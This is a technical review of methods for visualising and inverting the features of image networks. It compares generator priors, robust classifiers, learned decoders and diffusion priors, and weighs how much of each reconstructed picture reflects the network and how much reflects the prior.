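A simpler way to study a neuron is to look at the photographs that excite it most. Nguyen and colleagues object that the training photographs may be unavailable, may not include the most informative image, and don't show which of their contents matter. If a neuron responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, the grass may be irrelevant. They argue that grass in a synthesised image is better evidence that the neuron responds to grass.

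### Searching over codes instead of pixels

The decoder now serves as a generator G, which turns a code y of 4,096 numbers into an image. Φ_h(x) is the activation of neuron h in the *target network*, the network under study. Nguyen and colleagues look for the code that maximises

Φ_h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

with λ = 0.005. At each step, they run the generator and the target network, use backpropagation to find how each code value affects the neuron, and adjust the code. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

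Most of the restriction comes from the generator. The images G can produce form a set of at most 4,096 dimensions, far fewer than the number of pixel values in an image, so G cannot produce most of the noise patterns that would excite the neuron.

The generator learned only from the codes of photographs, so codes very different from those can give poor images. Nguyen and colleagues measured the standard deviation of each code value across validation photographs, and during the search they clipped each value to between 0 and three standard deviations. The lower limit is 0 because AlexNet sets negative responses to zero. Clipping improved the images substantially, but it limits each value separately, so the search can still reach combinations of values that no photograph produces.

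The penalty on the length of the code probably matters less. In the formula as printed, lengthening the code by 100 adds only 0.5 to the penalty. For comparison, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) report in *XDream* that the best ImageNet photograph for AlexNet's goldfish neuron gives an activation of about 41.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried generators for conv3, conv5 and fc7. Those for the convolutional layers usually produced repeated fragments, while those for fc6 and fc7 produced coherent objects, with fc6 giving the best pictures. In feature inversion, by contrast, early layers give better reconstructions, because inversion starts with a complete set of features from a real photograph, whereas here the search has to find them. Each conv3 feature describes a small patch and none represents the number of birds in the image, so the search can add a bird's head in several places. The convolutional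 codes are also much longer, which may make the search harder.

### Changing the images and changing the architecture

The generator had learned from ImageNet photographs and the fc6 features of CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on the output neurons of four other networks:

| Target network | Training images | Architecture | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | The encoder itself | The most realistic |
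| Scene classifier | MIT Places: 2.5 million images, 205 types of place | AlexNet | Good |
| Action classifier | Frames from 13,320 videos of 101 human actions | Heavily modified CaffeNet | Decent, but less sharp and clear |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 22 layers, different design | Worse than CaffeNet's |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 50 layers, further from CaffeNet | Worse than GoogLeNet's |

The scene classifier has the same architecture as the generator's original network but was trained on different images, and its pictures remained good. Pictures were worse for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, which were trained on the same images as the original network but have different architectures. This suggests that changing the architecture harms the pictures more than changing the training images does. The action classifier differs in both, so its result can't separate their effects, as Nguyen and colleagues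 acknowledge.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Like ImageNet, MIT Places consists of ordinary photographs, so it is a fairly mild distribution shift for a generator trained on ImageNet. The networks least like CaffeNet are also the deepest, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the gradient may become less useful as it passes back through more layers. In that case, the search would be failing rather than the prior.

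XDream uses the same fc6 generator without gradients, improving the codes with a genetic algorithm that needs only the neuron's activation. Researchers had already used it on neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. Xiao and Kreiman tested it on 100 neurons in each of four layers of several networks, including ResNets with 152 and 269 layers. In nearly every layer, the synthesised images typically excited the neurons more than the best of over 1.4 million ImageNet photographs did. For the goldfish neuron, for example, the activation was 72, compared with 41 for the best photograph. The exceptions were the early layers of two Inception networks, which are descendants of GoogLeNet.

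The generator can therefore produce images that very strongly activate neurons in quite different architectures. Xiao and Kreiman also retrained it on photographs of places and found that it worked about as well, which supports the view that the choice of training photographs matters little here. But they measured activation, whereas Nguyen and colleagues judged how realistic the images looked. Nguyen and colleagues also found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognisable its image was. It remains unclear why the images for ResNet-50 look worse.

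Hidden neurons were a harder test for the prior because they often respond to small patterns, while the generator had learned to draw whole photographs. Nguyen and colleagues compared the generator's images with those from *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), which used total variation and started the search from averages of real images. The two methods often produced the same pattern for a given neuron. Since their priors are so different, this is good evidence that the pattern comes from the neuron. The generator's colours and textures looked more realistic, but it drew human and animal faces poorly. Searching for a better code cannot correct this if the generator draws faces badly from every code.

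They also visualised hidden neurons in the scene classifier. An earlier study had highlighted the parts of photographs that excited each neuron and asked people to label those parts. The synthesised pictures generally matched the labels. The pictures for a neuron labelled as responding to television screens also showed people on television.

### Whether the pictures show the neuron or the prior

A coherent, naturally coloured picture could reflect what the neuron responds to or what the generator tends to produce. To find out which, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks with CaffeNet's architecture. Each network learned 2,000 classes, 1,000 of normal ImageNet photographs and 1,000 of altered ones. The researchers then used the same generator to visualise the output neurons for both sets of classes.

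| Alteration of the training photographs | Pictures for the neurons of the altered classes |
|---|---|
| Cut into quarters and rejoined in random order | Cut-up objects |
| Colour channels reordered from red-green-blue to blue-red-green | Objects in the swapped colours |
| Blurred | Objects with washed-out detail |

The images produced for neurons of the normal classes were often coherent, sharp and realistically coloured. The prior was the same for both groups of neurons, so the difference between their images must come from the neurons. This rules out the possibility that the generator draws a normal-looking object regardless of the target.

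Getting different images for different neurons doesn't rule out a bias towards images that the generator can draw. In the earlier two-pixel example, the generator could produce only (8, 2) and (2, 8). If one neuron responds to the first pixel and another to the second, the search gives (8, 2) for one and (2, 8) for the other, so this generator also produces different images for different neurons. But for a neuron that responds most to two equal pixels, the search still returns one of these two images, and nothing in that image shows that the neuron would respond more strongly to a different one.

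The fc6 generator may already have been able to produce the altered photographs. Xiao and Kreiman report that it can approximate arbitrary target images. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, compared it with BigGAN, a generator that produces photorealistic objects from a shorter code. The fc6 generator reconstructed random photographs much more faithfully. BigGAN tended to produce objects whatever the target, so a generator like it might fail the test that the fc6 generator passed.

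The altered classes also changed what the target networks had to learn. To distinguish a normal photograph from one with shuffled quarters, a network must respond to the arrangement of the parts, which ordinary CaffeNet never had to do for this purpose. Nguyen and colleagues conclude from their coherent pictures that CaffeNet's output neurons capture an object's overall structure, contrary to an earlier hypothesis that classifiers often learn only typical colours and textures. The experiment shows that the generator can reveal such structure when a neuron depends on it, but the generator might still supply a coherent arrangement when an ordinary neuron doesn't respond to how the parts are arranged.

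The grass in the lawn mower picture could likewise come from either the neuron or the generator, because both learned from photographs in which mowers often stand on grass. Altering whole photographs doesn't separate these possibilities. A more direct test would be to train a classifier on mowers in front of random backgrounds and see whether the same generator still produces grass.

In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked why some pictures don't show a whole object, such as those for dog classes that show patches of fur. They took five classes with such pictures and moved the photographs showing a standard view into separate classes. A network trained on the new set of classes then gave standard views for the new neurons, including a complete school bus and a standing terrier. The generator can evidently draw these views, so their absence from the original pictures probably reflects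 the mixture of photographs the neurons learned from. Only 2% of the school bus photographs showed a standard view, compared with 49% for the brambling, a bird whose pictures were usually complete. But this proportion doesn't explain every case. It was almost the same for cups (18%), which lacked standard views, and joysticks (19%), which often had them.

The quality of the pictures also depended on how well the target network had learned. Nguyen and colleagues trained one network on 10% of ImageNet and another on 25%, until both had memorised their training photographs. With the same generator, the pictures from these networks were recognisable but worse than those from a normally trained network.

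### Testing the pictures on people

Nguyen and colleagues judged nearly all of these results by eye, because they knew of no rigorous way to measure how interpretable an image is. They tried random combinations of the penalty weight, learning rate and number of steps, and kept the settings that gave the best-looking images. Choosing settings this way favours realism whether it comes from the neuron or the generator, so a realistic image is weak evidence about the neuron. This is less of a problem for the altered-classes experiment, because choosing the best-looking images would work against cut-up and blurred ones.

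A survey of activation maximisation, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), warns that a powerful prior raises the risk of misleading pictures, because it can be unclear whether a detail comes from the prior, the network being visualised or both. It also notes that the fc6 generator can produce a surprisingly wide range of unrealistic images.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured whether such pictures help people predict what a network responds to. They studied feature maps in GoogLeNet, each made up of one filter's responses across the image. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a feature map and nine that did the opposite, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised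 reference images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthesised images.

The synthesised images came from Olah and colleagues' hand-designed method, which uses no trained generator, so the study doesn't test how well people would do with Nguyen and colleagues' pictures. It does suggest that a set of photographs can be more useful than synthesised images, despite the objection that photographs leave unclear which of their contents matter. Seeing nine photographs may help people pick out what they have in common. But photographs were still better in a second experiment, where participants saw only one strongly activating image. They answered correctly 73% of the time with photographs and about 65% with synthesised images.

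That experiment included 13 people without expertise in neural networks and 10 experts, and the two groups didn't differ significantly. In the main experiment, choosing feature maps that looked especially interpretable didn't significantly improve accuracy.

All the new photographs excited the feature map either very strongly or very weakly. This makes the task easier, so the accuracies are close to an upper bound. Using photographs as the test images could also favour photographs as references. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how a network behaves on natural images. This is reasonable for many uses, but the task can't measure how well a picture reveals a response to something rare or absent in the dataset.

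### Later generators and diffusion models

Applying two generators to the same neuron shows how much a picture depends on the prior. Wang and Ponce did this with neurons in monkey visual cortex, using the fc6 generator and BigGAN in the same sessions. For one site in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, the fc6 generator produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like animal on grass. Both pictures contained a similar curved edge and excited the site about equally. Someone who saw only the BigGAN picture might conclude that the site responds to birds.

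Across all sites, the two pictures for one site were only slightly more similar than pictures for different sites, with average similarity scores of 0.414 and 0.397. The difference was statistically significant but small, which suggests that the overall appearance comes mostly from the generator. The choice of generator also affected whether the search worked in the primary visual cortex, where the firing rate rose significantly in all ten searches with the fc6 generator and in none of the ten with BigGAN. In the inferior temporal cortex, the two generators performed almost equally, with 67 and 65 successes out of 106.

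More recent methods often use diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, and adjusts both the initial noise and the text guidance at every step to maximise a neuron's activation in the final image. For four neurons that all respond to water, the pictures showed four different kinds of water, and each neuron responded only weakly to the pictures made for the other three. This check is useful because it relies on the neurons' responses rather than on how the pictures look. However, the search starts from the name of an object in the training photographs that most activate the neuron, which could steer it away from patterns that have no such name.

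Augustin and colleagues also changed real photographs to raise or lower one neuron's activation. In a photograph of a fiddler crab, raising one neuron's activation strengthened the sandy background, and lowering it removed the sand. The crab hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence that it was a fiddler crab changed greatly. These edited photographs are more direct evidence than grass in a synthesised picture of a lawn mower, because they can be compared with the original. The search penalised changes to the crab, which directed the changes to the background, but it did not specify that sand should appear or disappear.

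*DEXTER* (2025) searches only over the text prompt and leaves Stable Diffusion unchanged. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that such methods can miss patterns that are hard to put into words. Their own method uses no text. It aims to draw images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

where p(x) is the probability of an image under a diffusion model and s(x) is the activation. The logarithm is log p(x) + βs(x) plus a constant, so β sets how much realism to give up for a higher activation. Unlike Nguyen and colleagues' search, the method draws samples from the distribution instead of looking for its maximum, which could be an extreme and untypical image.

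Zhou and colleagues compared the new method with MACO, which fixes the strength of each frequency in the image, and with a method that searches over text prompts. They visualised 100 features of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, at similar levels of activation. Four people rated how clearly the images shared a meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92, MACO 1.92 and the prompt-based method 1.95. The raters didn't have to predict the network's responses, so a consistent set of natural-looking images could score well even if it misrepresented the feature. Zhou and colleagues caution that a prior based on natural images can miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

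Hand-designed priors are also still used. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualise the neurons that contribute to a classifier's decision. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) combines learned and hand-designed priors to visualise features inside a diffusion model by activation maximisation. It starts from an image that the diffusion model generated with the chosen feature amplified, then improves the image by gradient ascent with regularisation.

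## How the encoder's own training changes what can be recovered

The prior has less to supply when training leads the encoder to keep more of the image, or to keep it in a form that a search or a decoder can use. The clearest case is classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered with faint noise of the kind Szegedy and colleagues used to change a network's predictions.

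### Inverting robust classifiers without an image prior

Ordinary training looks for weights that minimise a classifier's average loss on photographs x with labels y. Robust training minimises the average of the worst loss within a small distance of each photograph:

E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ]

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained ResNet-50 on photographs altered to raise its loss. They altered each photograph in seven gradient steps, keeping the length of the change δ within ε = 3, then updated the weights to lower the loss on the altered photograph. A change of length 3, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 picture, moves each colour value by about 2 levels out of 255.

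One experiment inverted the features of the second-to-last layer by starting from a different photograph or from noise and minimising the feature distance by gradient descent, with no penalty, generator or special image coordinates. With the standard network, the result usually still looked like the starting image, even though its features nearly matched the target's. With the robust network, the result resembled the target, even from different starting images.

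To see why, suppose an image can change in two perpendicular directions, a visible shape s and a fine pattern h, and both start at 0. A standard network's feature is s + 100h, and its target value is 10. Gradient descent changes h 100 times as much as s and stops at about s = 0.001 and h = 0.1. The feature now matches its target, but the picture has hardly changed. Robust training discourages such a feature, because an adversary could shift it by 10 by changing h by only 0.1. If the robust feature is s + 0.1h, gradient descent ends at about s = 9.9 and h = 1, so most of the change is in the visible shape.

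Engstrom and colleagues measured this effect by limiting how far the search could move from the starting photograph. The standard network's features came close to the target within a short distance. The robust network's features did so only when the limit was much larger than the ε used in training, so the effect extends well beyond the small changes that training covered. Their other evidence on inversion is mostly visual, including recognisable inversions of structured random patterns and of objects from classes absent from the training set.

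"Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations" argues that inversions made with an added image prior are not fully faithful to the model, and that robust networks avoid this problem. But robust training builds an assumption into the encoder, since a person chose which changes the network should ignore. The robust network is also a different model from the standard ResNet-50, with an ImageNet accuracy of 57.9% compared with 76.1%, so its inversions don't show what the more accurate classifier retains.

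### Decoding the class scores of robust and standard networks

Better results from gradient descent could mean that robust features contain more information about the image, or only that their gradients guide the search more reliably. In the example above, each feature is a single number, and only the gradient improved. A trained decoder doesn't use the encoder's gradients at test time, so it can help separate the two explanations.

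In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021), Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues trained decoders on the class scores of three ImageNet classifiers: a robust ResNet-152, a standard ResNet-152 and a standard Inception-V3. Their decoder is based on BigGAN, which normally generates an image from a class label and random noise. They replaced the label with the full vector of scores z. At each normalisation layer, small networks turn z into a scale and a shift for every channel, so the scores affect every stage of image generation.

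The discriminator also receives the scores. For an image x, it outputs

D(x, z) = (w + Wz)ᵀ Ψ(x)

where Ψ(x) is a vector of features that the discriminator computes, and w and W are learned weights. The part with w judges whether the image looks real, and the part with Wz judges whether it fits the scores. This single adversarial loss replaces the pixel, feature and adversarial terms of Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2016 decoder.

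Four people compared pairs of reconstructions for 64 photographs and chose the one closer to the original. They preferred reconstructions from the robust ResNet to those from the standard one in 76.5% of cases. The robust network also did better on LPIPS, a distance between images computed from a network's features, with 0.314 against 0.376 (lower is better). The robust scores therefore probably contain more recoverable detail, and better gradients are probably not the whole explanation. People preferred ResNet to Inception in only 52.7% of cases, which could easily be chance with four people judging 64 pairs.

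Teterwak and colleagues also trained Dosovitskiy and Brox's older decoder on the robust network's scores. People preferred images from Teterwak's decoder 87.5% of the time, a larger margin than the one between images from the robust and standard encoders. Both decoders received the same scores, so the difference comes entirely from the decoders. The older decoder did slightly better on LPIPS, perhaps because it was trained with a similar loss. The team did not train the older decoder on the standard network, so we can't use it to check the ranking of the two encoders.

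They conclude that class scores contained the detail missing from earlier reconstructions, which were poor because the decoders were weak. This is plausible, but the objects may also be clearer partly because of what the new decoder learned about ImageNet. The robust network assigned only 54% of the reconstructions of correctly classified photographs to the original class, and the standard network 49%, so many of the reconstructions don't reproduce the scores they were made from.

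The effect of adding the same constant to every score is easier to attribute to the encoder. This shift leaves the class probabilities unchanged, but it altered the contrast and sharpness of reconstructions from the robust network. To test the encoder without the decoder, Teterwak and colleagues changed the brightness of photographs and measured the scores again. The average shift in the scores rose with brightness, so the robust network encodes brightness in a quantity that does not affect its class probabilities.

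Drawing new noise for the same scores changed the pose, position and size of objects, and often mirrored the image left to right but not top to bottom. The variation was larger for the standard network, which suggests that its scores determine less of the image. The decoder also gave better reconstructions from the robust network on small photographs, handwritten digits and clothing from other datasets, although the classifiers and decoders were trained only on ImageNet. In reconstructions of ImageNet photographs rotated by 90 degrees, textures survived but animals were badly distorted. Either the classifier or the decoder could have caused this, since the animals in their training images were almost all upright.

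### Does the robust advantage depend on the decoder's loss?

Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, repeated the comparison with a simpler decoder that mirrors the encoder's architecture. They inverted conv5 of a robust and a standard AlexNet and trained the decoder with three losses. The table gives accuracy in decibels (higher is better) and LPIPS (lower is better).

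| Decoder's loss | Standard, decibels | Robust, decibels | Standard, LPIPS | Robust, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 17.6 | 19.9 | 0.624 | 0.596 |
| Pixels and features | 14.5 | 17.2 | 0.713 | 0.601 |
| Pixels, features and discriminator | 15.1 | 17.2 | 0.547 | 0.567 |

Reconstructions from the robust encoder have lower pixel error with all three losses, but the LPIPS ranking reverses when training includes a discriminator. The first row is the fairest comparison because the feature loss in the other two uses the encoder under study, so changing the encoder also changes what the decoder learns to match. The robust encoder's advantage in the first row is 2.3 decibels, or roughly 40% less squared error. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues, using pixel and feature losses, also found that robust encoders did better, by 2.7 decibels for VGG-16 and 4.8 decibels for a residual network trained on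 small photographs.

Moderate robust training gives most of the improvement in reconstruction. Across AlexNets trained with increasing limits on the adversarial change, most of the gain in decibels came by the middle of the range. LPIPS was best there and worsened at higher limits. Classification accuracy fell throughout, from 53.7% with no robust training to 36.3% at the highest setting.

A learned prior still helps with a robust encoder. On the same robust AlexNet features, Engstrom and colleagues' search scored 16.7 decibels and the decoder trained with all three losses scored 17.2. The difference was clearer in SSIM, which measures how well local structure matches and is 1 for a perfect match. The search scored 0.18 and the decoder 0.36.

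### Current encoders with the same decoder design

The SigLIP comparison from the start of this reference applies the same approach to vision transformers. Allakhverdov and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each frozen encoder on 115,000 photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. Each decoder has four transformer blocks followed by layers that enlarge the image, and is trained to minimise squared pixel error.

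These encoders can output as many numbers as they take in, so the size of the output need not cause any loss of information. SigLIP, for example, divides a 224 × 224 image into a 14 × 14 grid and outputs 768 numbers for each position, which gives 150,528 numbers, as many as the image has colour values. Any loss in the features therefore depends on the function the encoder has learned. Allakhverdov and colleagues discard a little information before decoding, by scaling the feature vector at each position to length one.

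Each reconstruction's score was the similarity between its features and the original image's, computed with CLIP in one test and SigLIP2 in another. Reconstructions from SigLIP2 features scored significantly higher than those from SigLIP features at all four input sizes on both measures. The SigLIP2 measure could favour reconstructions from its own features, so it matters that CLIP gave the same result. Neither measure directly tests pixel accuracy, and a wrong colour might lower the score only slightly.

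SigLIP2 was trained to match images with captions, as SigLIP was, but also to write captions, predict hidden parts of images and produce consistent features for different views of an image. These extra tasks are a likely cause of the difference, though the training data also differed slightly, since SigLIP used English captions and SigLIP2 used captions in several languages.

They also compared several versions of CLIP with DINOv2, InternViT and SAM, a network trained to outline objects. Encoders with larger inputs or more image-based training tasks generally gave better reconstructions. But the encoders also differ in architecture, training data and input size (224 to 1,024 pixels), so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training task.

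Allakhverdov and colleagues also studied how SigLIP2 represents colour by editing its features. They swapped the red and blue channels of 1,024 photographs and fitted one matrix that turns the original features at each position into those of the swapped photograph. They required the matrix to preserve vector lengths and to restore the original features when applied twice, just as swapping the channels twice restores the photograph. On new photographs, decoding the transformed features gave nearly the same picture as swapping the channels before encoding and decoding. The decoder wasn't used to fit the matrix, so the result shows that SigLIP2 itself represents this colour change in a simple, regular way.

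A similar linear map reduced the blue in a picture, and applying it repeatedly removed nearly all of the blue. Another map turned the features of greyscale photographs into those of colour photographs, and worked well for skin, grass, trees and sky. The colours it added come from correlations in the training images, as do the colours that Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders added to greyscale HOG features. The map is therefore a learned prior that acts on the features instead of the pixels.

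### What a difference between reconstructions can show

When two encoders are compared using decoders with the same design and training images, a difference in reconstruction is evidence about the encoders. The quality of a single reconstruction is weaker evidence about its encoder, because the decoder supplies part of the image. Even the controlled comparison measures only how much that kind of decoder can recover, and the features may contain more.

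Suppose a pixel takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often. Encoder A outputs the value itself, and encoder B outputs 1, 3, 0 and 2 for those four values. Both keep all the information, so a decoder that can learn any mapping recovers the pixel exactly from either one. A linear decoder recovers it exactly from A, but from B it can do no better than return 1.5 every time, with an average squared error of 1.25. A comparison based on linear decoding would therefore rank A far above B, although they differ only in how they represent the same information.

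In practice, a reconstruction method can suit one encoder better than another. The untrained network that Onoo and colleagues used often produced an image of a single colour from CLIP's features, while Allakhverdov and colleagues trained working decoders for several CLIP models. They use the same decoder design for every encoder, which makes the comparison fair in one respect, but they don't test whether a different design would change the ranking. They acknowledge that a decoder may produce implausible images from features unlike those in its training set.

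The decoder's training images also affect the reconstructions. In *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained decoders for one frozen SigLIP2 encoder on four sets of images and tested them on ImageNet, varied photographs from the YFCC collection, and pictures of text. The scores measure how much the statistics of the reconstructions differ from those of the originals, so lower is better.

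| Decoder's training images | ImageNet | YFCC | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million | 0.462 | 0.970 | 2.640 |
| Web, 39.3 million | 0.529 | 0.629 | 2.325 |
| Web and synthetic, 64 million | 0.437 | 0.683 | 2.406 |
| Web, synthetic and text, 73 million | 0.435 | 0.702 | 1.621 |

The encoder is the same in every row, so poor text from the ImageNet decoder doesn't show that SigLIP2 discarded the information about the letters. Adding 9 million pictures of text helped far more than adding tens of millions of other images. The best training set also depends on the test, since web photographs alone gave the best score on YFCC and the worst on ImageNet.

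Tong and colleagues also decoded WebSSL, an encoder trained without captions. It scored better than SigLIP2 on all three tests, with 0.388 on ImageNet, 0.558 on YFCC and 1.372 on text. This supports Allakhverdov and colleagues' finding that training on image-based tasks preserves more of the picture. But on text, the two encoders differ by 0.249, whereas changing only the training images moved SigLIP2's score by 1.019. Tong and colleagues varied the training images only for SigLIP2, so they did not test whether WebSSL would keep its lead with each set. The scores also compare whole collections of images, so a decoder could score well with realistic images that differ from their originals.

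### Generating the detail that later layers lose

An encoder's training also affects how much detail remains at each depth. In *Generation as Reverse Encoding*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained decoders with 89 million weights each on layers 7 and 23 of DINOv3 (numbered from 0 to 23). The reconstructions scored 30.3 decibels from layer 7 and 19.9 from layer 23, so the squared error was about 11 times as large for the last layer. Because the decoders were the same size, the most likely cause is a loss of recoverable detail between the two layers.

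A larger decoder doesn't prevent hallucination. In one example, a decoder with 415 million weights, working from the last layer of DINOv2, turned a grey Christmas hat red. A reconstruction of the same photograph from layer 7 of DINOv3 kept the hat grey.

Shi and colleagues convert features back to pixels in steps. One generative model produces layer-23 features from a class label, then uses them to produce layer-7 features, which a small decoder turns into an image. The second step works like a diffusion model guided by the layer-23 features, so it can produce one plausible version of the lost detail instead of an average.

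A linear prediction from layer 23 explained 57.4% of the variance in layer 7, while the class label alone explained 4.2%. Layer 23 therefore leaves at most 42.6% of that variance undetermined, and a more flexible prediction might lower that bound. The generative model has to fill in the rest from what it learned on ImageNet.

The test that gave 30.3 decibels used layer-7 features from the original photographs, so it didn't measure the accuracy of that generated detail. If only the layer-23 features are available, the model has to generate the layer-7 features, and nothing in the method ensures that the hat will be grey.

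## Diffusion models as priors, matched and mismatched

The adversarially trained decoder returns one picture per feature vector and has to be retrained for each new encoder. A diffusion model, once trained on photographs, can serve as the prior for any encoder with computable derivatives. It can also return several different pictures for the same features.

### How a diffusion model learns what images look like

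Training starts by adding random noise to a photograph x:

z = x + τε

Here ε is normally distributed noise and τ is the noise level. Many models also shrink x as the noise grows, which only changes the scale. A network learns to predict x from z by minimising the squared error. As with the 2015 decoder of Dosovitskiy and Brox, the ideal output is an average, here of all the photographs that could have produced z. We write x̂(z) for this estimate.

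Let p_τ(z) be the probability density of noisy images at level τ. Its *score* is the gradient of log p_τ(z), the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable fastest. Tweedie's formula relates the score to the estimate:

∇ log p_τ(z) = (x̂(z) − z) / τ²

A network that removes noise therefore also supplies the score, and nobody has to compute the density itself.

To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, then repeatedly moves z a short way along the score and lowers τ. *A Posterior-Dynamics Framework for Imaging Inverse Problems with Pretrained Diffusion Priors* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a progression from coarse to fine. High-noise steps organise the global structure, and low-noise steps add texture and local detail.

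In the two-pixel example, 70% of the training images are (8, 2) and 30% are (2, 8). At a very high noise level, the estimate is close to their average, (6.2, 3.8). As the noise falls, the estimate approaches one of the two images. With an accurate score and small enough steps, 70% of runs end at (8, 2) and 30% at (2, 8), so the sampler, unlike the decoder, doesn't stop at the average.

### Adding the feature match at each step

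Bayes' rule splits the score of a noisy image given the features φ₀ into two terms:

∇ log p(z|φ₀) = ∇ log p(z) + ∇ log p(φ₀|z)

The diffusion model supplies the prior term, and the feature term pulls z towards images with the right features. Adding the two at every step would give correct samples, so different starting noise would lead to different pre-images, each appearing in proportion to its probability.

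The difficulty is the feature term. Its probability is an average over every clean image that could lie behind z:

p(φ₀|z) = ∫ p(φ₀|x) p(x|z) dx

This integral generally takes too much computation to evaluate. A popular method, diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), instead runs the encoder on the single estimate x̂(z) and follows the gradient of −‖Φ(x̂(z)) − φ₀‖² with a chosen weight. Other methods use different approximations. Such corrections are collectively called *guidance*.

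In the two-pixel example, both training images have the feature value 8, so the feature cannot distinguish them and the correct feature term is zero at every noise level. DPS instead encodes the average (6.2, 3.8) and gets 6.2, which is too low. The gradient therefore raises the larger pixel of the estimate and pushes most noisy images towards (8, 2), which the sampler returns in more than 70% of runs. Every sample still has exactly the right feature, so the feature-space error would not reveal the bias.

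Differences between guided samples therefore show only roughly what the features leave undetermined. Liu and colleagues note that more exact methods tend to need either extra sampling at every noise level or a linear measurement, and the encoders in this field are not linear.

### Diffusion priors for feature inversion

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, believe they were the first to use a diffusion model for feature inversion. They studied a privacy risk that arises when a phone runs the first layers of a network on a photograph and sends the features to a server, which runs the remaining layers. Anyone who can read the features on the server could try to reconstruct the photograph.

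Their model is similar to Stable Diffusion, which denoises a compressed code and then turns it into pixels with an autoencoder's decoder. They search over the generator's input, here the starting noise v, as Nguyen and colleagues did with the fc6 generator, rather than guiding each denoising step. The loss compares the finished image's features with the target and adds a total variation penalty. Each of the 1,500 iterations runs 20 denoising steps, and they rescale v to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one so that it resembles the noise the model normally starts from.

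They inverted features of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), all trained to classify ImageNet. One baseline searches over pixels and, as described, has no penalty. Another keeps the autoencoder's decoder but omits the denoising steps. The table gives SSIM, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged over 100 ImageNet photographs.

| What the search adjusts | ResNet-50, layer 12 | ResNet-50, layer 24 | ResNet-50, layer 36 | ViT, layer 5 |
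|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Input of the autoencoder's decoder | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Starting noise of the diffusion model | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

At layer 36, the decoder alone accounts for 0.61 of the total gain of 0.79, so most of the improvement doesn't require the denoising steps. The pixel search is also a weak baseline without a smoothness penalty. The paper's other scores are harder to interpret. Its formula for PSNR, the accuracy measure in decibels, omits the usual squares, and it reports Inception Scores below 1, which is impossible under the standard definition.

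The method failed at still deeper layers, with an SSIM of 0.03 for layer 48 of ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues then added text as further prior knowledge, as some brain-decoding systems do. They chose ten photographs for each of three backgrounds (sky, grassland and snow) and gave the diffusion model the prompts "blue sky", "a piece of grassland" and "snow". The SSIM rose to 0.54 for ResNet-50, from 0.02 to 0.59 for ResNet-18, and from 0.02 to 0.56 for the vision transformer.

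Much of this gain could come from the prompt alone. A picture generated from "blue sky" without using any features might already resemble a photograph that is mostly blue sky, but Zhang and colleagues report no scores for such pictures. They also added a term that keeps the starting noise close to a normal distribution, but didn't measure its effect separately. A more specific prompt about a yellow pickup by the road didn't help, apparently because the model drew a truck with the wrong shape, texture and position.

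They obtained better results from CLIP's final output, with an SSIM of 0.50 without text, compared with 0.33 for the decoder alone and 0.11 for pixels. They suggest that CLIP keeps more of the image because it has to support many tasks. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that an encoder's training affects how much can be recovered.

All these experiments used a model trained on a broad collection of pictures to reconstruct ordinary photographs. They don't show what happens when the prior was trained on images unlike the ones being reconstructed.

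### Reconstructing faces with a model of bedrooms

In *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this with separate diffusion models of faces, bedrooms and churches. The measurements were damaged pictures instead of neural network features. In the inpainting task, they deleted a random 70% of the pixels and added slight noise to the rest.

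Their method also searches over the starting noise, with two changes. It keeps the noise vector at a fixed length, because random vectors with so many values nearly all have about the same length. It also sets aside some of the known pixels and uses them to stop the search before it fits the measurement noise. To save memory, the model runs only three denoising steps, so without a target it produces a blurry sketch.

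The table gives accuracy in decibels for 100 pictures of each kind. Bold marks three-step priors that match the pictures.

| Prior | Faces | Bedrooms | Churches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps, trained on faces | **33.78** | 27.78 | 23.56 |
| Three steps, trained on bedrooms | 32.76 | **28.88** | 24.22 |
| Three steps, trained on churches | 32.62 | 28.66 | **24.93** |
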